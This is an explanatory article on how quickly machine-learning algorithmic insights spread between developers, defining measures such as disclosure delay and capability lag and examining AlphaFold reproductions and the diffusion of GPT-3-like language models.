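# How quickly algorithmic breakthroughs in machine learning spread between developers

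## What an algorithmic breakthrough is and how to time its spread

An algorithmic breakthrough in machine learning is a new method that lets developers build more capable AI systems, or equally capable ones at lower cost. Most developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, but some are university groups. When one of them finds such a method, others usually get it within months or years by reading about it, rebuilding it, hiring people who know it, stealing it or discovering it themselves. The speed of this spread affects how long one company or country can stay ahead of the rest, and whether anyone could keep a dangerous method from reaching others. Estimates of that speed differ partly because people measure it between different starting and ending events.

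### Algorithmic insights

Most of what spreads between developers is too small to count as a breakthrough, and the broader term is "algorithmic insight". In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. They count both the idea and the practical knowledge of how to make it work, and they sort insights by the stage at which developers use them.

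**Training insights** concern how a developer builds a model. A model is a very large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts its training data well. The best-known training insight is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Another is the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

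**Post-training insights** are ways to change a model after its initial training on a large body of data, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

**Inference insights** apply when the finished model runs. One example is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so the model needs less memory. Another is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its steps before answering. Anyone who hears of this prompting method can copy it the same day.

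The RAND definition leaves out chips, raw data, weights, and any knowledge that is already public. Weights are the easiest of these to tell apart from insights. Anyone who copies a weights file can run that model at once, but gets only that model. Someone who learns an insight has nothing to run yet, but can apply it to every model they train afterwards.

Data are harder to separate from algorithmic insights because the two tend to arrive together. A collection of documents is data, while a better way of filtering documents is an insight. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, better data may account for most of the gains that people credit to algorithms. This affects how quickly gains spread, because a rival that learns a company pays doctors to write training examples must still pay doctors to write its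 own.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 10 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² operations.

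Suppose a developer can run 10²⁴ operations, and its usual method uses them to score 60% on some test. It then finds a method that reaches 60% with half as many, 5 × 10²³. The developer can keep the same score and use less compute, or it can use all 10²⁴ operations and get the score that the old method would have reached with 2 × 10²⁴. Its effective compute is then 2 × 10²⁴, which is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing a twofold gain in terms of money: a result that used to cost $10 million now costs $5 million.

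The gain usually depends on how much compute is used, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function f(C), meaning that the new method using compute C/f(C) matches the old method using compute C. They trained small transformers against the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. So a single insight can be worth much more to a developer with many chips than to one with few.

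A small laboratory may not notice that an insight works. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Its inventors tested it in 2019 on models too small to run short of memory, and its value became clear only as models grew.

Gains from different changes also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes they tested and got 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. A rival that obtains half of a leader's techniques therefore cannot calculate its new position by multiplying the gains reported for each.

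Amodei, quoted by Josephson, roughly estimates that developers regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. How fast these gains add up is disputed, though the estimates conflict less than they seem to because they cover different things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes better data and post-training, is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Byrnes considers only the core learning algorithm and estimates that it has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He also points out that some important changes, such as training on human feedback or the ability to handle images, can't be expressed as an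 efficiency figure.

### How an insight gets from one developer to another

The simplest way for a breakthrough to spread is publication, which is how the transformer spread. Releasing code makes a method easier to adopt, because others can run it without rebuilding it. Releasing weights also reveals part of the method, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its design and study how it behaves. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that such models reveal much about how developers train, though developers withhold some details, such as the mix of data.

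A published description often omits the settings and failed attempts that its authors learned from. Other developers then have to reproduce the method by experiment, which can take far longer than reading the paper. Some of the missing information is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but have not written down. This knowledge spreads when practitioners change employers. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to Anthropic.

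Theft covers everything from hacking to bribing an employee. Insights are more vulnerable to theft than model weights, which are stored in very large files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some insights, including the idea behind the transformer, can be conveyed in a casual conversation.

Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product. Anyone who used the first reasoning models could see that they worked through a problem at length before answering, though a subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behaviour. *Are open models catching up*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes what follows as routine, with rivals identifying the key advance, reverse-engineering it and building it into their own models. Even without the details, it helps rivals to know that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute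 mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know the goal is within reach and put their effort there.

Independent rediscovery differs from the other items on the list because no information passes from the discoverer. It is included because it ends the discoverer's monopoly as surely as a leak does, and because secrecy does not prevent it. Developers read the same papers, buy similar chips and run into the same problems, so it is not surprising when two of them reach the same answer. Rediscovery is often hard to tell from reproduction; for example, a team that hears a rumour and then works out the details has done some of both.

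### Four measures of speed

Four measures recur in discussions of spread:

- *Disclosure delay* is the time from a discovery inside one organisation until outsiders learn that it exists.
- *Reproduction time* is the time from disclosure until another developer has a working equivalent.
- *Time to independent rediscovery* is the time from the first discovery until another party finds the same method without information from the discoverer.
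- *Capability lag* is the time from the leader's reaching some measured performance until a follower reaches it, by whatever means.

An invented case shows how far apart they can be. The five companies in it do not exist.

- **1 February 2024.** Alder finds a training method that halves the compute needed for a given result. It tells nobody.
- **1 August 2024.** Birch, which has heard nothing from Alder, finds the same method and also keeps quiet.
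- **1 October 2024.** Alder releases a model that it trained with the new method, using 10²⁵ operations. The model scores 70% on a well-known test.
- **1 January 2025.** Cedar releases a model that also scores 70%. Cedar used the old method and 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
- **1 February 2025.** Alder publishes a short description of the method. Dogwood starts work on it the same day, and so does Elm, a much poorer company.
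- **1 June 2025.** Dogwood has a working version.

| Measure | From | To | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure delay | Alder's discovery | Alder's description | 12 months |
| Reproduction time | Alder's description | Dogwood's working version | 4 months |
| Independent rediscovery | Alder's discovery | Birch's discovery | 6 months |
| Capability lag | Alder's 70% | Cedar's 70% | 3 months |

All four answers are correct. Six months is how long Alder was the only developer with the method (its secret lead), because Birch had it from August. Alder would never know that Birch had it, so it would think its lead had lasted sixteen months, until Dogwood caught up.

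Some of the dates are also debatable. If Alder's model was so cheap that rivals guessed at a new method on the day of its release, then outsiders learned in October 2024 that the method existed. The disclosure delay shrinks to eight months and the reproduction time grows to eight, although the events are the same. Real cases have this ambiguity whenever a company releases a product before explaining how it works, or never explains it.

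Some of these measures are easier to observe than others. Test scores and release dates are public, so capability lag has good statistics. Companies record discovery dates internally, and those dates become public by accident, if at all. Companies like Birch seldom announce that they had made a discovery earlier and not disclosed it, so the public record probably understates how often rediscovery happens.

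Capability lag is easy to misread because a follower can match a performance without learning the method behind it, as Cedar did by buying twice the compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They tried to separate the effect of compute from progress shared across the field and from advantages particular to one developer. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best models, so this kind of substitution matters a great deal there. Developers' own techniques mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. This gap also reflects good datasets and engineering, so it is an upper bound on the contribution of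 secret methods alone.

Cedar could also have used less compute by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of Alder's. Epoch AI describes an early demonstration in which a distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. A follower that relies on distillation can close most of a gap in test scores but may still be unable to build the next model without a leader to copy from.

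A developer can also know a method but be unable to afford it. Elm read the same description as Dogwood, but if the cost of training a leading model falls from $100 million to $50 million, a company with $5 million is still shut out. Real gaps are about this large. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Even a developer with enough money faces a delay. A follower that understood a leader's method on the day of release would still need a new training run, which Epoch AI puts at perhaps three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly judge that a stolen training recipe is worth little to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, unless the thief can sell it to someone who has them.

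### A method that would need little compute

Elm's problem would disappear if the method needed hardly any compute. The human brain learns languages, trades and sciences from far less text than a language model reads, and it uses about as much power as a light bulb. Some researchers, including Byrnes, expect that someone will eventually find an algorithm that learns in a similar way with similarly few resources. Others doubt that such a compact method exists. If it does, and a single developer finds it, the cost of chips would no longer hold rivals back, and the developer's lead would depend almost entirely on rivals not knowing the method. People disagree about whether the developer could keep it secret. A compact idea is easy to leak and may be easy to rediscover, but a small team working on cheap hardware has few people to watch and little need to show outsiders anything. It is also unclear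 how long the secret would have to last to make a difference.

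## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold and its open reproductions

Several groups have rebuilt the leading programs for predicting protein structure and published how well their versions work, so reproduction is easier to time here than in most of machine learning. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, produced AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind, announced a successor in 2026. The developers disclosed less about each new system than about the one before, so the cases give some idea of how much it matters whether a developer releases its code.

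### What AlphaFold 2 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its structure. Determining one structure by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

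*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how AlphaFold first searches public databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences position by position. This multiple sequence alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. For example, when two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other.

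The network then works on two tables. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues, in which the network builds up an estimate of their relative positions. Over 48 successive blocks, the network uses each table to update the other. It relies heavily on attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, which lets a network learn which parts of its input matter to which other parts. The network also uses geometry to refine the pair table. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network revises its estimate for each pair by looking at the pairs that connect both residues to a third.

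Finally, the network produces coordinates. It treats every residue as a rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. Most earlier programs predicted distances between residues, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. Because AlphaFold 2 outputs the shape directly, training can use errors in the final positions to correct every part of the network.

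DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a biennial competition to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. The experimental structures used in training came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. To get more examples, the team used a trained version of the model to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained again on a mixture of experimental structures and confident predictions.

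### RoseTTAFold and the conference talk

DeepMind outlined its method at the CASP14 conference at the end of November 2020 but did not publish a full account until July 2021. In between, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose entry had come second, tried to build something similar from the outline.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas from the talk:

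- give the network the alignment itself, where earlier programs used statistics computed from it;
- use attention to connect residues that are far apart in the chain;
- pass information back and forth between the sequence and pair tables;
- refine atomic coordinates directly;
- train the whole network on the error in the final shape.

The talk did not explain how to fit these together, so the group tried many arrangements. A network with two tables already did much better than the laboratory's CASP14 entry. The group then added a third track, which carries three-dimensional coordinates alongside the tables from early on, and named the program RoseTTAFold. It was partly a new design, since AlphaFold 2 has no such track.

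RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test, on 15 May 2021, and over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard targets. The laboratory therefore had a working system within five and a half months of the talk. It was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware may be part of the reason, since their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they had to use fragments totalling 260 residues. Even so, researchers used RoseTTAFold's predictions to solve four sets of X-ray data that they had failed to solve using known structures.

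The papers on RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 both appeared on 15 July 2021. The RoseTTAFold paper has 32 authors, many of them from outside Baker's laboratory, and the AlphaFold 2 paper has 34. These counts are only a rough guide to how many people built each program.

### OpenFold and the missing training code

With its paper, DeepMind released pseudocode (a step-by-step description of the algorithm), a working program and the trained weights. Anyone could then run AlphaFold 2, but the release did not include the training code. A team led from Columbia University rebuilt that code as OpenFold. Their preprint, *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2022), appeared on 22 November 2022, sixteen months after DeepMind's paper.

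OpenFold performed about as well as AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper on the training data, reports an OpenFold training run on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. On 90 protein domains from the next CASP round, OpenFold scored an average of 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. To save money, the team used DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 weights to predict the extra training structures, so the training was partly distillation.

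With the training code, the team could also test how much data the method needs. In the journal version, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) report that OpenFold still predicted unfamiliar shapes well when trained on less data, even after they removed nearly all examples of some basic structural elements, such as helices. A rival with the design but only part of the data might therefore have come fairly close to matching AlphaFold.

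### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe a design that relies less than AlphaFold 2 on the alignment of related protein sequences and replaces its moving rigid pieces with diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. Here it starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into a plausible structure. The paper also reports that removing most of the complicated final stage of AlphaFold 2 had little effect on accuracy, which meant rival developers could leave it out.

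The AlphaFold 3 paper appeared on 8 May 2024 with detailed pseudocode and free access to a server for non-commercial use, but no code. DeepMind released code for running the model that November (Abramson et al., 2024, *Addendum*). The weights remain restricted. *Blitz* (2026), which presents a way to speed up the model, reports obtaining them through an official access process for non-commercial work and says its users must apply for them separately.

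Other developers had not waited for the code:

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 3 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial at first, later open to commercial use |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | Open to commercial use |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | Open to commercial use |
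| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold team | October 2025 | 17 | Open to commercial use |

HelixFold3 and Chai-1 came out before DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 came out in the same month as the code, too soon for its developers to have built it from that code. Judging by the licences, one motive for the hurry may have been that drug companies could not use AlphaFold 3 itself.

How close the copies came depends on the test. On PoseBusters, which checks predictions of small molecules bound to proteins, Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. According to Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, OpenFold3-preview came slightly below AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and much further below it on antibodies bound to their targets. Developers' own comparisons need some caution, because many models announced as equal to AlphaFold 3 did worse when outsiders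 tested them, according to *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* by Tamarind Bio, which runs such models for customers.

Tamarind Bio did confirm a later group of claims. On 172 antibody interfaces from a benchmark called FoldBench, AlphaFold 3's published success rate is 47.9%. Tamarind measured 67.1% for Protenix-v2 and 71.1% for ESMFold2, an open model released on 27 May 2026 by the Californian research organisation Biohub (2026). On a stricter set of antibodies, ESMFold2 scored 65.5%, AlphaFold 3 60.9% and Protenix-v2 58.2%. Judged on antibodies, open models may have needed about two years to catch up with AlphaFold 3, although they had roughly matched it on other tasks within months.

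### Isomorphic's unpublished successor

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine). The 27-page technical report contained test results but almost no description of the method. On the proteins and drug-like molecules least similar to its training data, IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press summary of the report. IsoDDE also predicted binding affinity (how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins) more accurately than slow physics-based simulations.

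In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* (2026), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the OpenFold work at Columbia, compared Isomorphic's advance to an "AlphaFold4" but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said only that the models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the gains came from compute, data and algorithms.

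Outsiders disagree about how much of IsoDDE's performance comes from private data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get private structures from other companies, and that nobody outside knows what they contributed. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz, thinks private data was not essential, because his team was finding large gains with public data. If Corso is right, rivals should be able to match IsoDDE without data from Isomorphic's partners.

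One team has come close to IsoDDE on antibodies. In July 2026, the OpenDDE Project released a model called OpenDDE, with its training code, under a licence that allows commercial use (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, OpenDDE Project, 2026). The paper credits seven people, who started from the published AlphaFold 3 design, made its main component three times as wide, added a stage that refines the parts of each residue, and trained for 414,000 GPU-hours. OpenDDE scored 70.0% on the FoldBench antibody test, against 75.6% for IsoDDE. Tamarind Bio measured 76.1% for OpenDDE on the same benchmark, which would put it level with IsoDDE. The two OpenDDE scores differ by about ten of the 172 interfaces, possibly because the testers ran the model differently.

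The OpenDDE Project describes its accuracy as "IsoDDE-level" but acknowledges a remaining gap, and it does not claim that level of accuracy for drug molecules. Its developers found that accuracy in predicting how proteins bind each other was a poor indicator of accuracy with small molecules, and they concentrated on protein-protein binding. *STORM*, a November 2026 paper on predicting binding affinity, still listed IsoDDE's scores as the highest reported on several benchmarks.

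The day after IsoDDE's release, a competitor, Deep Origin (2026), claimed in a press release that its own docking program had already reached the same accuracy on drug molecules in August 2025. The program also draws on physics, so even if the claim is correct, Deep Origin probably reached that accuracy by a different method.

The five months between IsoDDE and OpenDDE are therefore a capability lag on one task. The reproduction time is unknown, because without a description of Isomorphic's method, nobody can tell whether a rival has found it. OpenDDE may have matched IsoDDE on that task mostly by scaling up a known design. The lag may also understate Isomorphic's lead, since Jaderberg says the company has other versions of IsoDDE that use different data.

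### What made reproduction possible

| Original | What followers had | Follower | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Conference talk | RoseTTAFold | 5½ months | Less accurate |
| AlphaFold 2 | Paper, pseudocode, code for running it, weights | OpenFold | 16 months | About equal |
| AlphaFold 3 | Paper, pseudocode | HelixFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 | 3–6 months | Close on many tasks, behind on antibodies |
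| IsoDDE | Test scores | OpenDDE | 5 months | Close on antibodies, no claim on drug molecules |

AlphaFold 2 had the fullest release but took the longest to reproduce. One likely reason is that few people urgently needed a second AlphaFold 2 when they could download the first. Another is that later teams had more to build on. The OpenDDE Project, for example, thanks the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams for their code and, in some cases, training data. The table shows that withholding code gave DeepMind a lead of only a few months on most of what AlphaFold 3 could do, but given these other factors, it can't show that withholding code makes no difference.

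Detailed pseudocode probably helped more than the program itself. Several teams used AlphaFold 3's pseudocode to get close to the original without seeing any of its code, whereas Baker's laboratory, with only a talk to go on, had to experiment and built a weaker system. Other developers will often have less to work from, because a company that expects to profit from a method has good reason not to publish detailed instructions, and Isomorphic didn't publish any. The followers' skill also mattered, since Baker's laboratory was already second in the world when it heard the talk. A breakthrough in a field with few experts would probably spread more slowly.

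DeepMind trained AlphaFold on public data, taking protein structures from an archive that anyone can download and sequences from public databases. Language models also depend on paid-for data that rivals cannot download, such as examples written by doctors. The same trend has reached biology. When the company Genesis announced its proprietary model, Pearl, the essay *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* (2025) noted that Genesis had not disclosed where the model's synthetic training data came from.

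Compute was a modest obstacle. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, OpenDDE's training would cost about $830,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. Leading language models cost far more to train, which is one reason outsiders took longer to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

CASP also helped followers, because its blind test gave them a target to measure themselves against and convinced the whole field at once that the problem was solvable. A developer that wanted to keep a discovery secret could choose not to enter. Public benchmarks are a weaker substitute, because answers can end up in a model's training data. *BioEmu2* (2026), for example, dropped 590 test cases from two protein benchmarks to prevent this. Its comparisons also covered only models with public code, since outsiders can't run a program like IsoDDE to check its scores.

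## Language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in a paper in May 2020. Training it on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The paper gave the design and main training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through its own servers. The most detailed account of how other developers obtained similar models is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022.

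### Seven months and 23 months

Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3 itself. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it used all its weights for every token, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, China's PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, were weaker, but he included them because they were interesting for other reasons. He worked from public documents and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, so a GPT-3-like model that its owner never announced would not appear in his data.

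The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights that DeepMind finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first model that Cottier accepted as a successful copy of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta released to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

A developer starting from scratch would probably take longer than seven months to follow a leader, because DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Still, Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The length of the gap also depends on which dates are compared. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months later. Outsiders saw a gap of about a year and a half, because DeepMind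 did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021.

The 23-month figure may be too low, because OPT-175B may not have been as good as GPT-3. Cottier required a copy to score within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B only just passed, with an average accuracy about 2% lower on 14 tests. People who used both models often found OPT much worse. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable overall, and he later said he probably would not count it if he were starting again. The next candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI announced in August 2022. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, and using it instead would lengthen the wait for a GPT-3 equivalent whose weights others could obtain to 26 months.

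### What a copy cost

Cottier estimated what each project needed, with ranges that he was 90% confident contained the true cost:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

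Most of the saving came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which is up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 chips OpenAI used. Meta also had public software to build on, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits the training of one model across many chips.

Few developers wanted an exact copy, though. Cottier distinguishes replication, which means training a model of the same design to about the same performance, from incremental research, which changes an existing method a little and produces something comparable or better. He found that incremental research produced nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B. Gopher was larger than GPT-3, for example, and several others were built for Chinese or Korean. A developer that can afford to train such a model usually has more to gain from a better or different one, which also makes for a more publishable paper. So the 23 months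 before the first replication are a poor measure of how soon other developers were able to replicate GPT-3, since some could have done it much earlier but had no reason to.

### Compute, skill and attention

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main barrier, followed by expertise. For an average project, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text (7 to 97 times). He was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

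Cottier acknowledges that salaries are a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right people. Skill and compute can also partly replace each other. He estimated that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because the team would have needed to get nearly everything right the first time. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it, because the budget would have covered some failures.

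Cottier cites EleutherAI as evidence that compute was the bottleneck. The group began trying to replicate GPT-3 in July 2020, relied on donated computing time, and stopped at a model with 20 billion weights. Sid Black, its main developer, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought Black was overconfident, because the team never got to attempt a full-size model and would probably have met unforeseen problems. Still, he thought there was a more than 20% chance that the group would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough chips from the start.

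A lack of compute also can't explain why Google was slow. Google had enough chips to train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but by Cottier's estimate it took about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper to produce a better one, PaLM. He thinks Google and DeepMind lacked the knowledge of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. Once GPT-3 had shown this, both companies could supply everything else themselves.

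Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and for six weeks few people outside the field paid attention. In July 2020, early users began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Within about two weeks, web searches for the model rose from 1–2% of their peak to the peak.

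Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of this was due to the paper, the excitement around it or talk between insiders. He also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have taken six months to discover a model like GPT-3 or the scaling trends behind it. Six months is therefore a rough estimate of the lead OpenAI could have had by keeping its work secret, though it rests mostly on compute trends and a few researchers' opinions.

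Several of the people who made GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, taking their knowledge with them. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of that year, well before OPT-175B. Anthropic published no such model at the time, so Cottier's dates would not reflect this. Anthropic's case would also be a poor guide to how fast outsiders can catch up, since its founders already knew how to build such a model.

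### What the developers disclosed

All nine teams published details of their model's design and training settings. Cottier estimates that knowing the settings saves 8% (1–20%) of the compute needed for a replication, because the follower can skip many trial runs. Training code was less often available, which he thinks delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. As with AlphaFold 3, withholding code did little to slow a follower that had skilled engineers and a good description of the model.

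Publication delays seem to have had a larger effect on how quickly methods spread. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both apparently waited partly to keep powerful models from becoming widely available too soon.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. It left the model's size, design, training data and training compute out of the technical report that came with the release in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Buck and Anders of Redwood Research say, without giving a source, that OpenAI had finished the initial training about seven months before the release.

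OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, but in July 2023 SemiAnalysis reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion weights, divided among 16 "experts", only a few of which worked on any one token. This design lets a developer build a larger model without a matching rise in the cost of running it. OpenAI did not confirm the details. If they were correct, the design became public only about four months after GPT-4's release and eleven months after its initial training ended.

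### Chinchilla and silent rediscovery

In March 2022 DeepMind reported in its Chinchilla paper that, to make the best use of their compute, developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, when about twenty would have been better.

The saving in compute was large, but its exact size is uncertain. Cottier calculated that a developer following DeepMind's formula could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, using 15 billion weights and 1.2 trillion tokens, or nearly 80 tokens per weight instead of the usual 20. The formula came from the third of three methods that DeepMind used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that this method's published results disagreed with the other two and fitted the data badly. The margins of error were also implausibly narrow,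 because they would have required more than 600,000 experiments and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. These errors cast doubt on the threefold saving more than on the basic advice to train smaller models on more text.

Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, but they don't say how they know this or how much earlier it was. If they are right, at least one other company probably found the result independently and told nobody, so keeping the paper secret would not have given DeepMind exclusive use of the method.

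Several companies could plausibly have found this result separately. They were all spending millions of dollars on training runs, so they had good reason to check how best to divide the compute, and they needed only a series of smaller models to do it. But OpenAI and Anthropic may not be two separate cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have brought the result, or the early evidence for it, with them. The result may also have spread by rumour. Buck and Anders say they often hear good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

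### Publication since 2022

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language model developers, which he listed as Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less openly than they had in the previous three years, because he expected them to care more about protecting their lead and their commercial secrets as models improved. On the evidence up to 2026, he was right. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was the first clear sign of this, and the company later also said little about the method behind its reasoning model o1.

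Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google and DeepMind merged their main AI laboratories, also made it harder to publish research, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

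A six-month embargo adds to the disclosure delay of every paper it covers, which matters in a field where rivals might find the same thing in that time. However, employees who leave can still remember what the embargoed papers contain.

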